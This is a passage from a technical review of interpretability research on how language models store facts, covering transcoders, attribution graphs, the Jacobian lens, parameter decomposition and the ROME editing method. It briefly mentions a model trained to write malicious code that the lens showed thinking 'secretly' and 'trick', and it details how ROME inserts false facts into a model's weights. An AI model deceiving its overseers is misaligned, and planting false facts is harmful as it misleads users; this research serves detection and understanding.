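Removing the least effective 70 percent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1 percent of its value. Removing 85 percent raised the loss by 0.07. But removing 70 percent still leaves 99 million of the 331 million virtual weights, 34 times as many as the model has parameters. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average, though many only slightly. The researchers estimated that keeping 90 percent of the total helpfulness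 would take 2.4 percent of the weights, which is still about 8 million, and that keeping 99 percent would take 13.6 percent, or about 45 million.

Interference is real, but removing it doesn't leave a short, readable list, even in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the model might look much simpler when described in other units, such as parts of speech. Some of the transcoder's features were polysemantic, but the "utions" example doesn't depend on the transcoder because it involves only tokens, whose meanings are not in dispute.

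It is less certain how well the findings apply to large models. In a frontier model, the two scores may be practical for weights that lead directly to an output token, but they don't scale well to the rest. Researchers had earlier found many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suggested that these weights were interference, but didn't measure their effect on the loss. Large models have wider streams but also far more to represent, and it isn't obvious which matters more.

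Another drawback of virtual weights is that an engineer who wants to delete stored data cannot remove only one of them, even after identifying it. Turner and colleagues note that removing a virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the real parameters. The weight from "IN" to "utions" comes from two rows of 256 numbers each. Changing the first row would alter the score of almost every token after "IN", and changing the second would alter the score of "utions" after almost every token.

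### Was the evidence for superposition misread?

Cammarata, who helped find several of the classic examples of polysemantic neurons, argued in his October 2026 essay that researchers had misread them. He now thinks the car-and-cat neuron detects a V shape that cars and cats share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news article relaying MIT Technology Review's reporting. If so, this neuron is like the one for mammals.

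Cammarata makes a similar argument about the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In InceptionV1, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. He and Chris Olah, who found the circuit in 2019, took this to mean that the network stored the car there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

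Cammarata's most persuasive evidence comes from retraining the model. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. When he kept the model size and training data the same but used newer design choices that help deep layers learn, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 percent of them. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons forces a network to combine unrelated things, the smallest versions should have done this most. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several specific ones. These results test the superposition account and count against it, at least for the neurons of this image model, but they depend on Cammarata's own judgement of what counts as interpretable.

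In the essay, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 percent of poles had one main job and 7 percent had two related jobs, while 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. The two results come from different models, tools and standards, so comparing them doesn't show how much more interpretable neurons have become.

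Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new uses from its existing ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think this combination of uses arbitrary. But knowing this history doesn't settle whether the neuron has one function or three, and the 90 percent figure, which Cammarata describes as a broad pointer, depends on many such decisions.

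### The objections

In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Potts's criticism seems too harsh on the retraining experiments but fair for the estimate about language models. Hilton's and Cammarata's figures could both be right, since a label for each neuron wouldn't explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons work together.

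The more technical follow-up from Goodfire also makes a weaker claim than the essay's title. Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that the picture is "not that every neuron means one thing". But sorting a neuron's activations by function, as they did, can resolve some apparent polysemanticity. For instance, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that responds to both a password-cracking tool and one of the Gospels, and adds "John" in both cases.

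Findings on mixture-of-experts models also conflict somewhat. Cammarata found them roughly as readable as dense models, whereas *The Expert Strikes Back* found their neurons less polysemantic, with a gap that widened as the router used a smaller share of the experts. The two may be measuring different things, since *The Expert Strikes Back* tested how well a few neurons at a time could identify a concept, while Cammarata judged what each neuron responds to.

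The choice of texts is a more serious difficulty, at least for anyone looking for stored data. testingthewaters argues that interpretability should predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so it isn't enough for a description to work on ordinary text. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier research in which the explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

A neuron's rare function could easily go unnoticed. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on 1 percent of a collection of 10 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, and on 10,000 of these it serves a function unrelated to its main one. A researcher who looks at 1,000 of its strong activations, chosen at random, has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no example of the second function. A label that describes only the main function would still be right for 99.99 percent of the strong activations. A passage that a model has memorised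 may be this kind of rare text, so a high average score for such labels is weak evidence that no neuron has a special function for the passage.

Nobody outside Goodfire seems to have checked the 90 percent estimate yet. inneratom-ai have announced a labelling study that would do so.

### Readable neurons and tangled connections

The two sides may be partly talking about different things. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that something like superposition exists in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition is much more necessary in the stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, about 459,000 in total, and they all write to a stream of 4,096 numbers, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise,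 and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Further evidence comes from a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into parts. It found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons, but one would expect it to find more if the neurons held many more features than their number.

Linsefors presents this as a belief about models close to full capacity. It is not a settled result, but it fits the evidence well. The connection from the token "IN" to the output "utions" runs through the stream without passing through any neuron. Even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, interference weights of this kind would remain.

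The number of connections would also remain an obstacle. Llama-3.1-8B has about 102 billion pairs of neurons in different layers. Each pair has two virtual weights, because the later neuron reads the stream with both *g* and *u*. That makes more than 200 billion direct connections between neurons, about 25 times the number of parameters, before counting attention. Labels on the neurons would help a lot by telling researchers what each connection joins, but researchers would still have to find out which connections matter.

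### What a labelled neuron would reveal about stored data

Suppose Cammarata is right and researchers could soon label nearly every neuron in a model. The labels would help them explain how the model uses its neurons to produce an output. If it recited a paragraph about the *Titanic*, they could list the neurons that contributed most and describe what each one added. They could also use a label such as "ocean liners" to predict roughly what else removing that neuron would impair.

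A high share of neurons with a single function wouldn't tell us where the memorised paragraph about the *Titanic* is stored. Cammarata describes a *Titanic* neuron whose weaker activations include stories of other voyages and steam engines. Such a neuron would probably be active for the paragraph, but also for encyclopaedia entries, film reviews and questions about icebergs. The combination of neurons and attention heads that produces each next word distinguishes the paragraph from other texts, but most of these components would have other uses. Removing the *Titanic* neuron could damage all the model's information about the ship and still leave parts of the paragraph intact. A model could in principle have a neuron that responds only to one much-repeated text, but finding many neurons with a single function wouldn't imply that any of them responds to a single document.

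A label also would not identify the documents that shaped the neuron. For example, some of the documents that first shaped the "do it yourself" neuron may have contained the letters "iy" and nothing about home repairs, so a search for training texts that match its current label would miss them.

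## How much of a model's computation can interpretability explain?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how the parts of a model combine to produce an output. Most describe the model's activations in terms of units that they hope are easier to understand, then trace how those units affect one another. A smaller group takes apart the weights themselves. This is closer to what someone looking for stored data would want, but so far it has worked only on small models or small parts of larger ones.

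### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of a long list. It takes in one vector at a time, such as the residual stream at one token after a certain layer. The autoencoders that Arora and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B have 32,768 features, eight times as many as there are numbers in that vector. An encoder computes an activation for each feature. A decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions, each scaled by its activation. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

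loss = |original vector − rebuilt vector|² + λ × sum of feature activations

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features. Suppose an autoencoder could reconstruct a vector with a squared error of 4 using 20 features, or with an error of 1 using 60 features, where each feature has an activation of 1. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 6 and 7, so training favors the shorter description. If λ is 0.05, they are 5 and 4, so it favors the more accurate one. Researchers choose λ, so they partly determine the length of the description.

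The training loss doesn't refer to meaning, so researchers label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. The labels are often convincing, but the features leave part of each activation unexplained, and the model needs that part to predict text well. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) reports that when OpenAI replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, the altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after a tenth of its training computation.

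The list of features isn't unique either. Barez and colleagues describe a known problem in which features can change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Another problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general feature should cover. For example, a feature for American cities can end up excluding New York and Los Angeles.

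An autoencoder describes what the activations contain at one point, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder, like the one that stood in for the MLP of the tiny language model, has a similar structure but predicts an MLP's output from its input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a version called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Its loss again has two terms:

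loss = squared error over all layers + λ × sum over features of tanh(*c* × *d* × *a*)

Here *a* is a feature's activation, *d* is the length of its output vectors taken together, and *c* is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so making a strongly active feature even stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty is therefore close to a count of the active features.

The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. Its average reconstruction error was 21.7 percent. For a smaller model with 18 layers, a transcoder with 10 million features had an error of about 11.5 percent. When the researchers replaced every MLP in this smaller model with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in half of the test cases. The test excluded tokens that the original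 model predicted incorrectly or that were easy for it to predict.

### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's researchers use these transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features affected one another on a particular prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might identify Texas as the state containing Dallas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might repeat the ending of a similar sentence from its training data.

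The researchers run the model on the prompt and record its activations. They then replace the MLPs with the transcoder but keep the recorded attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws from the others. They add any difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output back as an error term. With these corrections, the substitute model exactly reproduces the original's activations and output on this prompt.

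Next they calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, so it contributes 2 to the "Texas" feature's input. If other features contribute 1 and error terms contribute 0.5, the total input is 3.5. The graph accounts for all of it, but nobody can interpret the 0.5 from the error terms.

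Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections. A program therefore removes those with little influence on the answer, which typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth and loses about 20 percent of the explanation. The researchers then label what remains and group similar features by hand. In the finished graph, the "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features that promote saying a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate features that promote "Austin". A direct path also connects "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

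The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

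This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step about Texas, but weaker evidence of how much that step normally contributes, because the researchers pushed features to negative values, which goes further than removing them.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The examples in their paper come from that quarter. In one failure, a user asks for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refuses. The graph shows almost nothing but error terms at the scrambled words, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal. The transcoder had probably learned few features for such unusual text. A memorised passage or an obscure name might cause the same difficulty.

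Keeping the attention patterns fixed causes other failures. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers B when asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks B as the correct option, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened through attention.

A transcoder can also get the right result through different steps from the real model's. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but if the real model passes the signal from layer to layer, the graph omits those steps. Ameisen and colleagues checked for such differences by changing activations in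 both the substitute model and the real one. The effects were similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers.

Anthropic later released tools that draw these graphs for models with public weights. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Goodfire, replicated and extended the method.

### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Transcoder features may not be necessary. Arora and colleagues, whose small circuit for verb agreement appeared earlier, also compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features. They used Llama 3.1 8B and sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does", not "do".

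They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, and set everything else to its average value. They scored the resulting circuit on what they call faithfulness:

faithfulness = (margin with the circuit − margin with nothing) / (margin with the full model − margin with nothing)

The margin is the correct verb's lead over the wrong one. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's margin that the circuit recovers, with both measured from a baseline in which every neuron is set to its average value. If the margin is 5 for the full model, 4.6 for the circuit and 1 for the baseline, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.9. The researchers also set only the circuit's neurons to their average values and kept the rest unchanged, to check whether important neurons remained outside the circuit.

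About 200 of roughly 459,000 neurons did nearly perfectly on both tests, about as well as the autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons had favoured the features. Some earlier researchers had used an MLP's outputs to the residual stream instead of its neurons' activations, which made circuits about 100 times as large. They had also used a noisier method to estimate each neuron's effect.

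Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons. But Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen's team selected neurons by the size of their activations, not by their effect on the answer, which seems a fair objection. The newer result is also limited because it rests mainly on a simple point of grammar.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example in a version of Llama trained for chat. They found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer, and picked out 23 whose descriptions fell into the same groups Anthropic had found, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of each group except "state" had the expected effect on the answer. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital.

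Two different methods found similar steps in two different models, which is reassuring. Neuron circuits also don't require a second network, so they have no reconstruction error. But they leave attention unexplained, because the estimates treat attention patterns as fixed. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

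### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. This method takes an activation vector from the middle of a model and ranks the words that the vector tends to make the model say, immediately or later. It does not trace a circuit.

To build the lens for one layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream there would change the stream at the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian. The researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 texts, which removes effects specific to one context. To read an activation *h*, they then compute:

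lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* × rescaled(*J* × *h*))

*J* is the averaged matrix and *U* is the unembedding matrix, which the model normally applies only after its last layer. An older technique, the logit lens, applies *U* directly to a middle layer, as though every layer used the same coordinates. *J* corrects for the changes between layers.

When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted. But the lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". The model seems to have been keeping track of its progress and of the instruction to introspect.

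The lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers. A larger limitation is that most of what a model represents lies outside the directions the lens picks out, which the researchers call the J-space. When they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. So the lens seems to reveal an important part of the computation, but not the much larger part that runs without the J-space. The lens also doesn't show which weights produced a word on its list, or where the information came from.

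Outside tests have had mixed results. Anthropic published commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, one of which includes a replication of some findings on an open model. But *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did not work on that much older and smaller model. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, distinguishes the lens from the J-space, which is useful because the lens could be informative even if the researchers were wrong to compare the J-space to a workspace in the human brain.

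### Taking the weights apart

All these methods start from activations. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. Researchers began developing it at Apollo Research and continued at Goodfire, where Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues produced the latest version, called VPD. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices plus a small remainder:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + remainder

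Each part reads one direction, *v*, and writes another, *u*. If the dot product of *v* with the incoming activations is 2, the part adds 2*u* to the output. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows superposition.

A matrix can be split like this in countless ways, so VPD searches for a split in which the model needs only a few parts at a time. A second network estimates how important each part is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training program then weakens or removes the parts rated unimportant and penalises any change in the model's output. It does this with random combinations of those parts and with combinations that an adversarial search selects to change the output most.

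Testing many combinations keeps VPD from overlooking parts that cancel out. Suppose one part adds 3 to the score of "Paris" and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a simpler test might miss both. But removing only one changes the score by 3, so VPD has to count both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found 9,972 parts in use, of which the model needed about 205 for a typical token. But keeping only the important parts made its predictions noticeably worse:

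| What the model keeps | Loss | Equivalent share of training computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column gives the share of its training computation the original model had used when it first predicted text equally well. Together, the parts contain nearly everything in the matrices, but the short list of parts for each token leaves out a good deal.

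The lists can also be wrong in rare cases. With a longer adversarial search than the one in training, the researchers found combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal changed the output drastically. Such combinations are extremely unusual, so the researchers don't consider perfect robustness necessary, but they expected to do better. They also left out the embedding and unembedding matrices, which contain more than half of this model's parameters and store associations between tokens.

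The method let the researchers change which emoticons the model predicted by editing one part by hand. They say in a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the approach is more or less ready for models that people care about. A commenter doubted this, arguing that transformers don't seem very sparse.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) provide some evidence for caution in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They gave a language model five texts, four that activated one part and one that activated a different part, and asked it to find the odd one out. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the parts that VPD found scored 0.20, the same as guessing, while those from their own method, which links each part to a feature in the activations, scored 0.62. Because they developed a rival method, VPD's own team might get better results with it. They also decomposed one weight matrix of a much larger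 model, Qwen-3-8B, but that matrix holds only about 0.2 percent of the model's parameters.

### Models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained new models instead of trying to untangle a finished one. They forced most weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. To explain a narrow task, such as a simple pattern in computer code, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't need, and what remained was often small enough to draw on a whiteboard.

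In a post also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao says that these circuits hold for a whole task, not just one prompt. He also says that weight-sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, so developers will probably never train a frontier model this way. Keeping these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) describes a cheaper method, which splits the weights of an existing model into sparse matrices.

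A researcher in an Anthropic fellowship programme replicated OpenAI's main results, but presents evidence in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that the circuits don't match what the full model computes. Removing the rest of the model may force the remaining parts to do the task in a way that the full model doesn't.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights without choosing a task first. They set one MLP weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

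recovery = 1 − (remaining rise in loss / rise in loss without the weight)

If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that rise to 0.0002, recovery is 0.8. A good rule had to recover at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of all tokens. Restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 0.25, which excluded rules that were too narrow.

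In OpenAI's sparse model, 15 percent of the nonzero weights had a short rule for when the weight matters that held reliably on new text. The share was 9.6 percent in another sparse model, 1.5 percent in a dense model of the same design, and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Training a model to have few connections therefore helps a lot, but most of its nonzero weights still have no short explanation. Even when a weight has such a rule, the rule doesn't fully explain what the weight does.

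### Explaining a prompt and listing what the weights hold

An attribution graph shows the features that were active on one prompt, joined by connections that depend on that prompt's attention patterns and error terms. The graph for the Dallas prompt includes Texas and Austin, but nothing about the plot of *Hamlet*, because the model didn't use that information. Researchers would need a prompt for everything the model has stored to build an inventory from such graphs, so they would already have to know what to look for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim similarly argue that research that starts from a chosen behaviour can work very well for that behaviour, but doesn't give an overall account of what the model contains.

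The graph can even miss things that shaped the answer it describes. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for well-known people and things suppress them. The suppressed features don't appear in the graph, even though their inactivity is part of why the model answers.

A list of features covers many prompts, but it isn't an inventory of stored data. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders divided the contexts more finely. A feature for one kind of "during" describes something the model can represent rather than a text it has stored.

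The weights between features are the same for every prompt, so they would be a better basis for an inventory. But they include a lot of interference, as the connection from "IN" to "utions" showed. Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter it out by counting a connection more heavily when its two features are often active together. This made many connections easier to understand, but it works poorly when one feature suppresses another, because the two are rarely active together.

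The researchers had their clearest success when they limited the subject to addition. They gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these features then made sense. For example, some features responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and made answers ending in 5 more likely, while others estimated the total. This worked because the researchers could list every possible question, which nobody can do for everything a language model might have learned from the web.

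Parameter decomposition comes closest to an inventory of what a model's weights contain, since its parts add up to the weight matrices apart from a small remainder. But each part performs an operation, such as helping to close brackets. As with neurons, reproducing a stored sentence could take many parts, so no single part would correspond to the sentence.

### Is a full explanation possible?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that people need to understand AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. He compared the goal to an MRI scan and set Anthropic the target of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. A scan could meet that target without listing everything a model has stored. Anthropic already uses the J-lens this way. For instance, in a model researchers had trained to write malicious code,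 the lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick".

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely given up on complete explanations as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues argue for starting from concrete safety problems and measuring progress on tasks that stand in for them. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat this pragmatic approach and the ambitious search for complete explanations as separate research programmes. They add that it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

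Other researchers still want to explain the whole mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, lists how to divide a network into the right parts as one of the unsolved problems. Sharkey has since helped lead the work on VPD. That team now thinks it is possible to decompose the weights of real language models, but expects new problems in larger ones.

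In *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that interpretability can succeed, because a model may be too complex to compress into an explanation a person could grasp. The numbers so far partly support this objection. If the number of parts grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 8 billion parameters would have more than a million parts, and their interactions would still need explaining. But no person would have to read the whole list. AI agents already write descriptions of neurons, and a researcher could search these for the few that matter to a question. Chris Potts dismissed Cammarata's essay as a hunch but has also written a reply to sceptics of interpretability, so it is possible to doubt a particular claim about neurons without giving up on the field.

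Pragmatic research could succeed completely without locating any stored data, because a developer can detect deception or steer a model away from a topic without knowing where any sentence is stored. A proposal by Bushnaq and colleagues is more relevant to locating stored data. They suggest describing each training update as a set of changes to the parts that VPD has found, which might show what the model learned from a particular batch of text and which parts the batch changed. They haven't tried this yet, and it would require the individual updates as well as the finished weights.

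## Where in the weights are facts kept?

Most research on this question has looked at the MLP layers. In 2020, Geva, Schuster and colleagues, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, noted that these layers made up about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, yet nobody knew much about what they did. The paper proposed reading each of them as a memory that pairs keys with values. Each neuron has a key *k*, the vector with which it reads the residual stream, and a value *v*, the vector that it writes:

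MLP output = sum over all neurons of ReLU(*x*·*k*) × *v*

If the stream *x* has dot products of 2, 0.5 and −1 with three keys, the output is 2*v*₁ + 0.5*v*₂. In a SwiGLU neuron, *g* and *u* together act as the key and *w* is the value.

To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues took 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They collected the 25 sentence openings in the training data that activated each neuron most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, such as text ending in "substitutes" for a key in the first layer and text about television shows for one in the last. They found 3.6 patterns per key on average, so many of these neurons looked polysemantic.

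The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, up to 3.5 percent of values most strongly promoted the token that came next in the text that best matched their key. In the first ten layers, almost none did. The upper-layer rate is far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance, but it leaves most key-value pairs unexplained.

A lookup in this memory also blends many values rather than returning a single entry. A typical text activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the token that the layer promoted most wasn't the top token of any single neuron in it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the memory description.

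*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a second version of the key-value view, which treats the activations of all the neurons in a layer as a single key, rather than treating each neuron as an entry. The matrix of output vectors turns that key into a single value. A layer then has infinitely many possible keys, and all entries share the same weights. The best-known experiments on locating facts use this version.

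### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing to find where a model retrieves a particular fact. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". The method has three steps:

1. **Clean run.** The researchers run the model normally and save its activations at every token and layer.
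2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses information about which landmark the prompt describes, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. **Restoration.** They repeat the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer they put back the residual stream from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point from the mixture.

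They repeat the third step for each token and layer in turn, and measure:

effect = probability with one state restored − probability in the corrupted run

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For a similar prompt about the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. If restoring one state raised the noisy run's probability to 0.462, it would recover half of what the noise had removed.

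Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring states near the end of the prompt in the last layers had a large effect, as expected, because the model has almost finished computing the answer by then. The new finding was a second site much earlier, at the last token of the subject. Restoring the state there after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss.

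They also restored the outputs of the MLPs and of attention separately. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. A single MLP usually has little effect in these tests, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once, often ten. This makes the effect easier to see but harder to attribute to a particular layer.

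A trace shows which activations carry the information, but connecting them to parameters takes another step. Meng and colleagues again restored a clean state, but this time fixed the later MLPs' outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. Fixing attention outputs in the same way made no such difference, so the middle MLPs seem essential for processing the subject's name. The researchers propose that each of these MLPs takes the name as input and outputs properties of the thing it refers to, and that attention in higher layers then copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt.

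They added a conjecture that matters for the later dispute: any fact could be stored equally well in any one of the middle MLPs.

### Editing one association

If a middle MLP holds a fact, changing its weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. Let *W* be the matrix of output vectors in one MLP, and *k* the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle". The MLP currently writes *Wk*. To make it write a new value *v*\*, the simplest edit is:

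*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

The new matrix gives exactly *v*\* for the key *k*. But it also changes the output for any other key *q* that overlaps with *k*:

change for *q* = (*v*\* − *Wk*) × (*k*·*q*) / (*k*·*k*)

In a memory with two neurons where *W* is the identity matrix, every key returns itself. An engineer wants the key (1, 0) to return (0, 1) instead. The difference between the wanted and current outputs is (−1, 1), and the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited key and keeps its output. The key (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6 with the edited key, so its output moves by (−0.6, 0.6), from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). If that key belonged to another landmark in Seattle, the edit would have changed what the model retrieves about it.

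ROME reduces this damage with a matrix *C*, which records how often different keys occur in a sample of Wikipedia text:

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

This version steers the side effects away from common keys. If almost every key in the sample were (0.6, 0.8), its output would hardly move, but the rare key (0, 1) would now return about (0.75, 0.25):

| Key | Before | After the simplest edit | After an edit that protects (0.6, 0.8) |
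| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |

A real MLP has thousands of neurons and much more room to keep keys apart. Even so, an edit to one fact can alter nearly all of the about 10 million entries in the edited GPT-2 XL matrix. The edit is called "rank-one" because the change is one vector multiplied by another, however many weights it alters.

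Meng and colleagues computed *k* by averaging the activations over several texts that end with the subject. They found *v*\* by searching for an output that made the model give the new answer while still describing the subject as the same kind of thing. Then they inserted thousands of false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4 percent of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, the right answer was more probable than the inserted one in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent before the edits. Ordinary training on the new fact reduced this to 40.4 percent.

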